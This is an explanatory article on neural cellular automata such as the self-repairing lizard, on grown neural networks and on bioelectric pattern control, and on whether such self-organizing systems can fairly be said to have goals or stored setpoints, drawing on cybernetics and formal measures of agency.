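# Goal-directedness and interpretability in self-organizing grown neural systems

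## Systems that grow from a shared local rule

A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update their states with the same small neural network, each using only its own state and those of its immediate neighbours. The best-known example grows a lizard. Alexander Mordvintsev, Ettore Randazzo and Eyvind Niklasson of Google and the biologist Michael Levin of Tufts University published it in 2020 with an interactive demonstration. The grid starts empty except for a single cell in the middle. From that cell grows a patch that gradually takes on colour and outline, and after about fifty steps it forms a green lizard, which then stays in place. According to Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’*, when readers erased a strip of the lizard with the mouse, it soon rebuilt itself.

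If a reader erases the tail from the picture, it grows back in the right place and at the right length. This is puzzling because no cell stores the picture. Each cell is sixteen numbers, with no coordinates and no connection to a central controller. All the cells share one network, which takes a few dozen numbers about a tiny patch of the grid and computes a small change for the cell at its centre. The network doesn't contain a drawing either, at least not one that anyone can simply read off. Something in the system must determine what counts as finished, but it is not obvious where that something is or whether "goal" is a fair word for it.

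The lizard belongs to a wider class of grown systems, in which a compact local rule builds the final structure over time without anyone specifying each part. Artificial neural networks that grow from a short artificial genome also belong to this class and raise the same questions, as do animal bodies, which take their shape partly through electrical signals between cells.

John von Neumann worked on cellular automata in the 1940s, and John Conway's Game of Life made them famous in 1970. Turing (1952), in *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, proposed a chemical account of growth in which substances he named morphogens react together and diffuse through a tissue, and random disturbances can turn a uniform mixture into a pattern. Ball (2015), in *Forging patterns and making waves from biology to geology*, traces the influence of that paper as far as geomorphology and criminology. For decades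 most people who worked with cellular automata wrote the rules by hand and observed the results. There are too many possible rules to try them all. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network?*, put the number at 2 to the power 512 for a two-state grid with 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, the format of the Game of Life. Some researchers used artificial evolution to search for rules. Hartl, Levin and Pio-Lopez (2025), in *Neural cellular automata*, single out early work by Miller, who evolved automata that grow and repair a French flag. Mordvintsev's group chose a target picture and used backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, to find a rule that produces it. The field has grown steadily since. Lemke, Ihm and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata*, found 396 relevant papers by the end of August 2026.

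### One step of the automaton

Several groups have rebuilt the lizard since 2020 and published their methods in detail. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (Masumori, Sato and Ikegami, 2026) uses a grid of 72 by 72 cells, with the target picture filling the middle 40 by 40. Each cell carries sixteen numbers, called channels. The first four are red, green, blue and alpha, which is opacity. The other twelve are hidden channels, which training never compares with the target picture, so they can carry anything that helps. The grid has 5,184 cells and 82,944 numbers in total, but only about 500 cells are alive once the lizard has formed.

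Each step first applies three fixed filters to every cell's 3 × 3 neighbourhood, one channel at a time. One filter returns the cell's own value. Another, the horizontal Sobel filter, estimates how steeply the channel rises from left to right by subtracting the left column from the right, with the middle row counted double. The third does the same vertically. Across sixteen channels, the filters reduce the neighbourhood's 9 × 16 = 144 numbers to 3 × 16 = 48, which are the cell's entire input. The cell therefore receives its own values and the slopes around it, but not each neighbour's individual values.

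The 48 numbers then enter the update rule, which is a small neural network. Its first layer has 128 units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces any negative result with zero. The second layer turns those 128 values into 16. The first layer has 48 × 128 = 6,144 weights and the second has 128 × 16 = 2,048, for a total of 8,192, plus a few constants. Most accounts give this as "about 8,000 parameters". That total covers the whole grid because every cell uses the same weights.

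Such a rule is compact in the sense that its number of weights does not depend on the number of cells, and none of the weights belongs to a particular place. It is not a compressed copy of the image, since the lizard picture is 40 × 40 pixels with four values each, or 6,400 numbers, which is fewer than the rule has weights. Some of the weights also seem to be there to help with training. A network needs 25 parameters to run the Game of Life, according to simulations that Quanta Magazine cites, but finding a rule by training usually takes a much bigger network than running it does. Lemke and colleagues mention a later design with as few as 68 parameters.

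The sixteen outputs are a change, which the cell adds to its present state:

s(t+1) = s(t) + f(neighbourhood at t)

Here s is the cell's state, t counts the steps, and f stands for the filters and the network together. Engineers call this a residual update. The rule keeps running after the lizard is complete, so the picture holds only if the changes are close to zero everywhere or cancel out over time.

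The first of two refinements is random updating. At each step, each cell randomly either updates or keeps its old state, so the cells do not update in sync. Mordvintsev told Quanta Magazine that growth with every cell updating at once "looked very unnatural", and others suspected that the randomness made the patterns robust. The results in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (Zuo, Shi and Liu, 2026) suggest that random updating helps in training but that a finished rule can do without it. Ten out of ten rules trained with random updating passed a test of picture quality, against three out of ten trained without it. All ten rules trained with it then kept their pattern for 4,096 steps with the randomness switched off. The benefit in training also depended on the settings, since four retraining runs without randomness succeeded once the learning rate was lower.

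The second refinement determines which cells are alive. A cell counts as alive if its alpha value, or that of any of its eight neighbours, exceeds 0.1. The program checks this before and after each update and sets all sixteen numbers of every dead cell to zero. In *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation* (Sato, Masumori and Ikegami, 2026), the seed cell starts with alpha and all twelve hidden channels at one and its colours at zero, which makes it a black dot. Its eight neighbours therefore count as alive from the start and can take on values of their own. Once their alpha exceeds 0.1, their outer neighbours come alive too. The living region can therefore grow only from its edge, and a grid stays empty once every cell has died.

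### How training finds the rule

A single step doesn't show whether such a rule works, so training unrolls the rule, applying it many times in a row, usually for a random number of steps between 64 and 96, before comparing the result with the target picture. The error, or loss, is the average squared difference between the picture and the four visible channels. Backpropagation works backwards through every step to find how each weight contributed to the loss, and training then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Backpropagation needs quantities that vary smoothly, so the states in Mordvintsev's system are continuous, unlike those in the Game of Life, where a cell is either dead or alive. The second layer of the network starts with all its weights at zero, so an untrained rule changes nothing. After about 8,000 to 10,000 rounds of training, the rule grows the target picture, a lizard.

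This training alone checks the rule only in a short window after the seed, so the loss does not cover later steps such as step 500. Longer unrolling would help, but it slows training and fills GPU memory. Mordvintsev and colleagues instead used a pool of 1,024 stored states, which begin as seeds and soon include lizards at every stage of growth. Each round draws eight states, runs them forward, updates the weights and puts the results back. The program also replaces the worst of the eight with a fresh seed, so that the rule keeps training on growth from scratch. A state that has been drawn several times has run for several hundred steps, and the rule has to work with whatever pattern it has reached.

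The last ingredient is deliberate damage. Before the run, the program erases a random circle from some of the states in the batch (three of the eight in Sato and colleagues' setup), and the loss then penalises any failure to fill the hole. Patterns can sometimes repair themselves without this training. Mordvintsev first noticed this when two simulated butterflies collided and one regrew a wing. But rules trained on half-grown and damaged states maintain and repair their patterns much more reliably, as Zuo and colleagues confirmed.

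The loss applies to only four of the sixteen channels, which makes the result harder to interpret. Kvalsund and Stovold (2026), in *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, point out that infinitely many trajectories through the hidden channels are compatible with the same visible image, so two automata can produce identical images and work differently inside. Training settles on one of these trajectories more or less by chance. When Sato and colleagues trained automata to grow the same lizard from different random starting weights, the hidden channels fell into different groupings each time.

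### Developmental encodings and bioelectric patterns

A developmental encoding is a compact description that a growth process unfolds into a larger network or body. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) contrasts it with a flat list of weights, because the genome specifies a process that constructs the network. The usual biological argument for such encodings is the "genomic bottleneck": a genome has to carry the instructions for a nervous system much larger than itself. In *MorphoNAS* (2025), the genome defines three morphogens in Turing's sense, the rates at which cells secrete them, and two numbers that control how nerve fibres extend and connect. On a field of 20 by 15 positions, one such genome grew a network of 31 neurons and 87 connections. Other encodings skip cell-by-cell growth. HyperNEAT, which *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026)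 uses, evolves a small function that takes the positions of neurons and returns the connections between them. Both kinds of encoding can be much smaller than the networks they produce. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) cites work by Shuvaev and colleagues in which small genomic networks compressed the weights of larger ones by orders of magnitude and kept much of their performance. Neural cellular automata can grow networks too. In a method called HyperNCA, a three-dimensional neural cellular automaton grows the weights of a network that then lands a simulated spacecraft.

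Animal cells keep a voltage across their outer membrane. Proteins called ion channels set this resting voltage, and gap junctions, which are channels that let ions and small molecules pass between neighbouring cells, allow a change in one cell to spread to the next. The distribution of resting voltages across a tissue is its bioelectric pattern. Levin's *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (2024) argues that such patterns store rough plans of anatomy, which the cells then build towards. Recent work on other animals supports the weaker claim that voltage affects shape. *Bioelectric state transitions enable de novo feather bud formation in developing skin* (2026) describes how a change in the bioelectric state of developing chick skin produces new feather buds. *Increased diameter of arteries and veins in the caudal fins* (2026) reports that inherited variations in zebrafish fin size mostly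 trace back to genes for potassium transport, although how potassium affects growth remains unclear. Neither finding requires a stored plan, because a signal can change the size of a fin without encoding its anatomy. The best-known argument for stored plans rests on evidence from flatworms called planarians.

| | Neural cellular automata | Developmental encodings | Bioelectric control of body shape |
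|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Grid cell with 16 numbers | Simulated cell or neuron | Living cell |
| Shared rule | One network of about 8,000 weights | Short artificial genome | Genome, ion channels and gap junctions |
| Product | Image or pattern | Wiring or weights of a neural network | Organ or body |
| Origin of the rule | Training against an explicit picture | Usually an evolutionary search for a high score | Natural selection |

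All three use the same rule throughout the system, their parts respond mainly to local conditions, and the rule does not specify the final form piece by piece. In *On Growth and Form, and Function*, Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026) compare a grid cell's numbers to the physiological state of a living cell, and the shared network to its gene regulation. They add that a real genome is also a generative model of the organism rather than a blueprint.

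The correspondence with biological growth is useful but loose. Growth on a grid is a wave of activity across existing squares, whereas living cells divide, move and push on one another. Hartl and colleagues, who are enthusiasts, acknowledge in their 2025 review that these automata treat cells as largely uniform, mostly ignore energy and metabolism, and are hard to connect to actual molecular pathways. Locality is also weaker in animals. Levin describes froglets in which amputating one leg changes the voltage in the other. HyperNEAT barely counts as growth. The rules also have very different origins. Ken Stanley, an AI researcher who has long studied evolution in computers and in nature, objected in Quanta Magazine that nobody ever showed evolution "an ideal form of a fish" and asked it for an encoding. The lizard automaton, by contrast, was given a target form and trained to encode it. Because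 a programmer supplies the target in such training, finding something like a target inside a trained automaton does not show that a salamander contains one too.

### Attractors and setpoints

Descriptions of all these systems use the term "attractor", which means a set of states that the system approaches from anywhere nearby. The starting states that lead there form the attractor's basin, and a system with a large basin can recover from a large disturbance. A system can keep changing after it reaches an attractor. Kvalsund and Stovold trained three copies of the lizard, ran them without random updating for thousands of steps, and found that none had come to rest. The image looked steady, but the underlying values kept oscillating very slightly.

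A setpoint is a value or pattern that a system compares with its present state and acts to restore. *Population data provide evidence against the presence of a set point*, a study of haemoglobin levels, defines it as a target level that the body defends through negative feedback and other processes, and contrasts it with a "balance point", where a quantity settles because opposing processes happen to cancel. *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* gives an everyday example of each. A car's cruise control stores a speed and uses the accelerator or the brakes to return to it. A lake has no stored level, but when more rain falls, its level rises until the outflow equals the inflow and then stays there. Both systems have an attractor because they return after a disturbance, but only the car has a setpoint.

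An amputated salamander limb regrows and stops growing when it is complete. Levin describes this as a homeostatic loop with a specific setpoint and asks how the tissue stores that setpoint. For the lizard, the answer is only partly known. During training, the loss function compared the grid's output with a target picture, but it did so outside the grid. After training, the target picture is no longer used, the weights are frozen, and no step of the program compares anything with a lizard. The weights and hidden channels might still do something equivalent. One observation counts mildly against the simplest version of this, in which every step reduces the distance to the stored picture. Sato and colleagues tracked this distance during growth and found that, for a smiley face with every cell updating at once, it rose above its starting value around steps 10 to 15 before it fell. The lizard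 showed no such rise, and training had never penalised one. Regrowth itself doesn't show whether the system makes an equivalent comparison, because an erased tail would grow back in either case.

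## What it means for a grown system to have a goal

Whether a regrown tail is evidence of a goal depends on how strictly "goal" is defined. A marble in a bowl, a room with a thermostat and the lizard automaton all return to the same state after a disturbance. All three have goals under the loosest definition, but none does, as it stands, under the strictest.

### Systems that return to a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives the loosest definition. It describes an optimizing system as one that moves towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin, and keeps doing so if disturbed on the way. One example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program runs, later steps correct it and the program still reaches the same answer. Colliding billiard balls don't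 meet the definition, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle doesn't either, because a water molecule placed outside does not tend to go back in.

The marble meets the definition only weakly, because it recovers from a push but a small barrier on the slope stops it. Flint compares it with a ball that has a robot to lift it over barriers, and treats the difference as one of degree. The thermostat qualifies if the system includes the heater and the room. The lizard qualifies only within its basin of attraction, since a grid whose cells have all died stays empty. Flint acknowledges that the definition is very close to that of an attractor, so calling the lizard an optimizing system adds little to the observation that it recovers.

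The definition does suit grown systems in one respect, because it doesn't require a division between the part that optimizes and the part that changes as a result. A robot moving a vase has such a division, but a tree doesn't, and neither does the lizard, whose cells both carry out the repair and undergo it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out the drawback that the definition doesn't specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent.

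Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, set a stricter condition in the 1940s. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tied purpose to negative feedback, so that a purposeful system acts to reduce the gap between its present state and a goal state. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea grew out of Wiener's wartime work on a device for predicting the paths of enemy aircraft. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early paper in the field, adds that the feedback loop carries information and that energy is irrelevant.

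That addition excludes the marble. Gravity both moves it and determines where it stops, and no signal about its position goes anywhere. In a thermostat, a weak signal from the sensor switches a heater that has its own power supply. But one has to look inside to see the difference. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to study an object through its outputs and their relation to its inputs, and from outside the marble can look just like a controller. If it rolls through thick oil near the bottom of the bowl, it approximately obeys

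dx/dt = −kx

where x is its distance from the bottom and k is a constant. The same equation describes the simplest feedback controller with a setpoint of zero.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby showed how little information a feedback system needs about its target. In the late 1940s he built the homeostat, a set of four connected units that each had a magnetic needle. When a needle strayed too far from the centre, a switch rewired its unit more or less at random, and this continued until all the needles settled. The machine had built-in limits for its needles but no description of the stable wiring it eventually reached.

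### Goals as useful descriptions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question from the standpoint of someone trying to predict the system. That person can work from the system's physical make-up, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or treat it "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance. On this view, ascribing a goal to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system will do.

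In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate the probability that a system is an agent from its behaviour. They compare two families of explanations. A device maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent does whatever best serves some goal, with occasional mistakes. If the two families are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability of an agent as the probability that the agent family assigns to the observed behaviour, divided by the sum of the probabilities that both families assign to it. They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. The odds favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1 when the triangle went straight to a balloon, and a device by hundreds of millions to one when it ran in circles for 25 steps.

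Whether an observer judges a system to be an agent or a device also depends on what the observer assumes about agents. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who assumed that agents never change their goals would have called the triangle a device, but one who allowed for rare changes was almost certain that it was an agent.

Orseau and colleagues note that a falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground, and the same goes for the marble. They place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The case for the intentional stance is much stronger for AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves in the board game Go, because its weights are a huge, apparently arbitrary list, while the goal of winning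 at Go takes only a few words to state.

On this measure, the lizard is probably closer to the thermostat than to AlphaGo. Like AlphaGo, it has a long list of weights, but its goal, the target picture, takes nearly as many numbers to write down. Compression would shorten both lists. An observer who knows the picture also still has to explain how the cells arrive at it.

Calculations like this don't settle what a system really is. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues that researchers should study thermostats "as if" they were agents, even if they lack something true agents have. Its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, since a system usually allows many interpretations.

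MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the probability with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. It measures how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal. For a single choice, the formula is

MEG = max over β of E[ log p_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

Here s is what the system observes, d is what it does, and n is the number of possible actions. p_β(d | s) is the probability that an observer assigns to action d, assuming the system pursues the goal. β sets how competent the observer expects the system to be. At zero, the observer expects random behaviour, and as β rises, it assigns more probability to actions that serve the goal. E is the average over what the system actually does. The formula subtracts the score for random guessing and uses the β that predicts best.

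Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 80%, and its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. Random guessing scores log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

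A thermostat that always heats when the room is too cold and never when it is too warm also scores 0.69 per decision, as does the marble if we treat rolling left and rolling right as its options. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any deterministic system can get the maximum score with respect to its own actions, and a system with a real goal can score low if the observer measures the wrong variables.

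The score is also higher for more demanding goals. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal region of a grid world from one square to as many as four, the score of the best policies fell, because more policies would have done well anyway. The lizard should score high, because its picture is a demanding goal. But computing the score means running alternative rules in the same environment, and they warn that this may be intractable in high dimensions. They suggest that reverse-engineering a network could identify the variables its goal concerns more reliably than observing its behaviour, although in 2024 they considered such methods to be in their infancy.

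Kenton and colleagues set the strictest condition. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the flow is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. A mouse that has learned that the cheese is usually on the right is an agent, because it would go left if the cheese moved and it had a chance to learn this.

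An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone alters the heater so that it cools, the thermostat still switches it on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat trained policies with frozen weights the same way, which would include the lizard. If the program subtracted each cell's computed change instead of adding it, the frozen rule would compute the same changes as before, and growth would fail. Retraining under the altered arithmetic could succeed by reversing the signs in the rule's second layer. By this standard, the lizard's goal-directedness comes from its training. It is an empirical question whether a salamander's tissue can find new means within one lifetime, or whether only natural selection can, over many lifetimes.

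| Condition for having a goal | Marble in a bowl | Thermostat | Lizard automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to a small target set | Yes, weakly | Yes, with heater and room | Yes, within its basin |
| Corrects errors through a signal | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Easier to predict as an agent than as a device | No | Borderline | Probably borderline |
| Choices are predictable from a goal | Yes, if rolling counts as a choice | Yes | Probably, but hard to compute |
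| Adapts when its actions have new effects | No | Only together with its designers | Only together with its training |

### Whether regulation requires an internal model

None of these definitions requires a system to contain a description of its target or surroundings, but a well-known theorem seems to. Roger Conant and Ashby published it in the 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*.

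In the theorem, a system's state and a regulator's action together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimizing its entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes heats and sometimes waits, and the two actions lead to different temperatures. The outcome would be more predictable if the regulator always produced, in that state, whichever of the two temperatures is more common overall, so the regulator isn't optimal. If both actions lead to the same temperature, varying them is needlessly complicated. The simplest optimal regulator therefore takes only one action in each state.

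The "model" in the theorem is only a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions. A lookup table qualifies, and so does always taking the same action, if that action suits every state. The theorem requires no memory, prediction or stored target. Under its definition, a heater that always keeps a house at 40 degrees is as good a regulator as one that keeps it at 20. The lizard's update rule already maps each neighbourhood to a definite change, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the rule to contain a picture of the lizard.

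Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle for linear systems in the 1970s. Under this principle, if a controller completely cancels a lasting disturbance, and still does so after small changes in the controlled system, its feedback loop must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For a constant disturbance, such as a steady loss of heat, the copy is an integrator, which adds up past errors. Its output keeps changing until the error is zero, and then stays at the level that cancels the loss. The principle doesn't guarantee that the controller also contains a representation of its target.

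It also does not apply to an erased tail. Erasing part of the lizard changes its state once, and any system with a large enough basin of attraction, including the marble, can recover from that. A more informative experiment would subtract a small constant from one visible channel at every step. If the picture still returned exactly to its old values, and did so even after small changes to the weights, this would suggest that something in the hidden channels works like an integrator.

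Later versions of the good regulator theorem reach stronger conclusions by requiring more of the regulator. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth considers a regulator that must store a summary of its observations before learning which of many tasks to perform. If the tasks are varied enough, the smallest summary that allows optimal performance amounts to a full probability distribution over the system's states. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that copes well with a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Both results require varied tasks or environments, whereas the lizard automaton has only one task.

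In 2025, Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as holding and updating beliefs about its environment, although the beliefs may be trivial. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* likewise notes that the formal conditions for interpreting a system this way are relatively weak. A system can therefore easily have an internal model in this sense, and finding one reveals little about how the system works.

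### Setpoints at many scales

Levin (2022) builds on the cybernetic notion of a goal in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, arranging systems along an "axis of persuadability" according to the most efficient way to change what they do. Changing what a mechanical clock does requires changing its hardware. Changing what a simple homeostatic system does requires a new setpoint, which means knowing how to read and write the setpoint but not how the system will reach it. Animals respond to rewards and punishments, and humans also respond to arguments. Levin argues that experiments should determine where a system belongs on the axis, and warns that attributing hopes and dreams to a thermostat doesn't help anyone predict or control it.

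Goals also differ in size. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, use the term "cognitive light cone" for the extent, in space and time, of the largest goal a system can pursue. A single cell regulates its metabolism over microns and minutes, while a group of electrically coupled cells in an axolotl, a kind of salamander, rebuilds a whole limb. Pezzulo and Levin argue that the coupling lets the group store a much larger setpoint than any of its cells could. They declare that Levin's laboratory receives funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that aims to develop AI inspired by biology.

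Pezzulo and Levin give the example of the newt's kidney tubule, which normally has eight to ten cells around a central channel. When experimenters made the cells larger by giving them extra copies of the genome, fewer cells formed the same structure. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent around on itself to leave the channel open. Pezzulo and Levin regard this as the pursuit of a fixed goal by variable means, which is William James's definition of intelligence. The example also bears on adaptation within one lifetime, since the tissue changed its method without any new evolution. But it doesn't prove that the tissue stores a diameter, because a physical constraint on the channel might produce the same result with cells of any size.

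In *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026) extend the framework to neural cellular automata. They define a goal as a target position in a space of possible states, and competence as the ability to get closer to that target from diverse starting positions. Read loosely, these definitions would include the marble. They make a stronger claim about regeneration, in which cells collectively sense their present shape, compare it with the target shape and act to reduce the difference. They write only that regeneration "may involve" such a comparison, "probably" through chemical, mechanical and electrical cues.

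### Virtual governors

*Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor*, a July 2026 preprint that Astonishing Labs also supported, argues that the parts of such a system can align to a goal that none of them represents. It calls this goal a "virtual governor", an objective that exists only in the signalling relations between the parts. The name comes from electrical power grids. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and each generator responds by producing more, without any information about total demand or the other generators. The falling frequency gives each generator a cue about the grid-wide shortage that it can act on. The preprint argues that prices provide the same kind of cue about scarce goods, and bioelectric networks about damaged anatomy.

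It then claims that this is "the only way" alignment can occur in decentralized systems whose parts don't explicitly represent the system's goals. It argues that parts that didn't respond to signals about system-wide problems would act independently of those problems and so couldn't reliably correct them.

A pattern's recovery from damage does not prove that the system represents the whole pattern. If every cell in a grid stores its own colour and drifts back to it after a disturbance, the picture recovers from any scribble, even though the cells exchange no signals and none of them represents the picture. The overall target is just a collection of separate local targets. Recovery is better evidence where the right action for one part depends on the others. The lizard's cells, for example, share one rule and have no coordinates, so only signals from its neighbours can determine whether a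 cell should be green.

Even then, the signal needn't measure an error. Grid frequency does, because it shows how far supply is from demand, but a cell in the lizard might receive information about its position relative to the edge and take on the colour that belongs there. The lizard would then recover even though nothing in it measured the damage.

The step from shared signals to a single objective is also weak. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* appeals to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining individual rankings of three or more options. Arrow proved that any method that always yields a consistent collective ranking and meets two modest conditions must follow one individual's preferences regardless of everyone else's. This individual, called the "dictator," is a member of the group, so the theorem gives little support to the idea of an objective that no member holds.

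A different mathematical result supports the idea, but it applies too broadly. For any stable attractor, one can construct a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as the system approaches the attractor. Every system that reliably recovers therefore behaves as if it were minimizing something, so by this standard even the marble has a governor. The preprint's own list of examples includes the centre of gravity of a hollow sphere.

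Its causal claim is more useful because experiments can test it. If the signalling relations hold the objective, changing them should redirect the whole system without anyone having to control each part. The preprint also allows for parts to leave the system, and interprets cancer as cells abandoning the body's governor for one of their own.

### Which connections can hold a pattern

Signals can keep a pattern stable only if the connections between the parts allow it. In *Topological constraints on self-organisation in locally interacting systems*, Sacco, Sakthivadivel and Levin (2025) use methods from the physics of magnets to investigate which connections do. They start with an ordered system and suppose that an error splits it into regions with different patterns. The boundary between the regions raises the system's energy by ΔE, but it also raises the entropy by ΔS because it could lie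 in many places. The boundary tends to form if the change in free energy, ΔF = ΔE − TΔS, is negative, where T is the temperature.

In a chain of L parts that can hold m different patterns, there are L − 1 places for the boundary and m − 1 patterns that could lie beyond it. This gives

ΔF ≤ C − T log[(m − 1)(L − 1)]

where C is the largest possible energy cost. C doesn't grow with the chain, because only parts within a fixed distance of the boundary are affected, but the logarithm does. At any temperature above zero, a long enough chain therefore loses its order. If C is ten times T and there are two patterns, a boundary is sure to be favourable once the chain has more than about 22,000 parts.

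In a two-dimensional grid, a longer boundary takes more energy, so order can survive at low temperatures. Sacco and colleagues also study networks made of tightly connected clusters. A cluster of n parts stays uniform if the coupling between its parts exceeds (T/2) log n, and at some temperatures whole clusters change state while staying uniform inside. They compare this with a body, in which each tissue is coherent but the organs differ.

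All of this assumes that the system minimizes free energy, as Sacco and colleagues acknowledge. A trained automaton needn't do so, and living tissue constantly uses energy to stay out of equilibrium. The computer scientist Péter Gács constructed a one-dimensional cellular automaton that can preserve information indefinitely despite random errors, which the equilibrium argument would rule out. The 2025 result is therefore a guide to which connections help, but it doesn't show whether a particular grown system will keep its shape. It also doesn't show where a target is stored, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the patterns contain.

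### Changing the setpoint and nothing else

A system can recover with or without a stored target, so we need an intervention to tell which kind it is. If some part of the system stores the setpoint, changing only that part should make the system correct towards the new value. Flint calls a similar property retargetability, meaning that a microscopic change gives the system a different target but leaves it equally robust. A robot that moves a vase has this property, because changing a few memory cells would make it move the vase somewhere else. A tree is an intermediate case, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the DNA in all its cells.

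A thermostat passes the test. Someone can turn the dial from 20 to 23 degrees without touching the sensor or the heater, and the room warms to 23 degrees and returns to 23 after a window has been open. The marble fails because the shape of the bowl both sets the target and pushes the marble towards it. Tilting the bowl moves its lowest point, and the marble settles there, but nobody can change the target and leave the corrective mechanism alone. A lake fails for the same reason, since raising its outlet raises the water level, but the outlet also drains the water.

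The lizard's target could most obviously lie in the cells' state or in the rule that all the cells share. To test this, an experimenter could rewrite the hidden channels of a finished lizard and keep the weights fixed. If the cells then built a different form, and rebuilt that form after damage, the target would lie at least partly in their state. If only a change to the weights had this effect, the target would lie in the shared rule, much as a tree's leaf shape lies in the DNA of all its cells.

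The experimenter should predict the new form before making the change, because almost any change to a complicated system alters the result. If the lizard turns into a shapeless blob, that shows only that the altered part was necessary. A failure to redirect the system is also hard to interpret, since the target may be spread over many numbers and the experimenter may have changed too few of them.

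If an animal's tissue changes shape only while a drug is present, the drug may be pushing the tissue away from its setpoint without changing the setpoint. The evidence for an altered setpoint is stronger if the new shape persists after the treatment ends and returns after fresh damage, as in two-headed planarians that regrow two heads when someone cuts them again.

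## Trained cellular automata and where they store their target

The experimenter chooses the target of a trained automaton and can repeat the training with one thing changed. Such experiments can show which kind of training makes a pattern last and which part of the system must differ for another pattern to grow.

### Reaching, holding and restoring a pattern

Mordvintsev and colleagues trained the lizard in three ways. Grow-only training starts every run from the seed, pool training also starts runs from the pool of stored states, and damage training also erases circles from some of those states. Zuo and colleagues trained ten automata in each way, five to grow a flower and five to grow a heart, using the same network and settings. All thirty produced an accurate picture at step 96 but behaved very differently afterwards.

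| Training | Median error at step 96 | Median error at step 4,096 | Still on target | Average recovery from damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow-only | 0.00007 / 0.00002 | 0.26 / 0.34 | 2 of 10 | −46% / −46% |
| Pool | 0.00011 / 0.00006 | 0.00065 / 0.00009 | 10 of 10 | −7% / +4% |
| Damage | 0.00043 / 0.00057 | 0.0007 / 0.0013 | 10 of 10 | +85% / +99% |

In each pair, the first figure is for the flower and the second is for the heart. A recovery of 100% means the automaton undid all the damage within 80 steps, and a negative figure means the picture got worse after the damage.

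The grow-only automata had the most accurate pictures at step 96 and the least accurate 4,000 steps later. The four failed flowers had errors of 0.24 to 0.39, whereas a blank grid has an error of about 0.06 against the flower. They must therefore have contained large areas of the wrong colour rather than simply fading away.

Grow-only training allows this because the loss does not depend on what the rule does after step 96, when the longest training runs end. The hidden channels may still be drifting by then, and they soon reach values that never occurred in training. The network still computes updates from these values, and some of the updates alter the visible channels. At the border, even a small error in alpha can bring empty neighbours to life and start new growth, which then has its own border.

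Zuo and colleagues added tiny random disturbances to finished patterns and measured how they changed over 64 steps. In the grow-only automata, the disturbances grew three- to fourfold on average, or by about 2% per step. At that rate, a disturbance of 0.001 would reach 1 after roughly 350 steps. In the pool-trained automata, the disturbances shrank to between a fifth and an eighth their original size. The measurement doesn't predict every case, since five automata in which the disturbances grew still kept their pattern.

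Stovold (2023) gives an example of such a failure in *Neural Cellular Automata Can Respond to Signals*. One grow-only automaton learned six figures, a heart and a gecko in three colours each, in training runs of up to 200 steps. When it ran for longer, the figures tended to fall apart, sprout other figures or turn into them. One blue heart sprouted a green one and then turned red. Sudhakaran, Grbic and colleagues (2021) had the same problem in *Growing 3D Artefacts and Functional Machines with Neural Cellular Automata*. Their buildings in the video game Minecraft became unstable when the automaton ran for longer than it had in training, so they added a pool.

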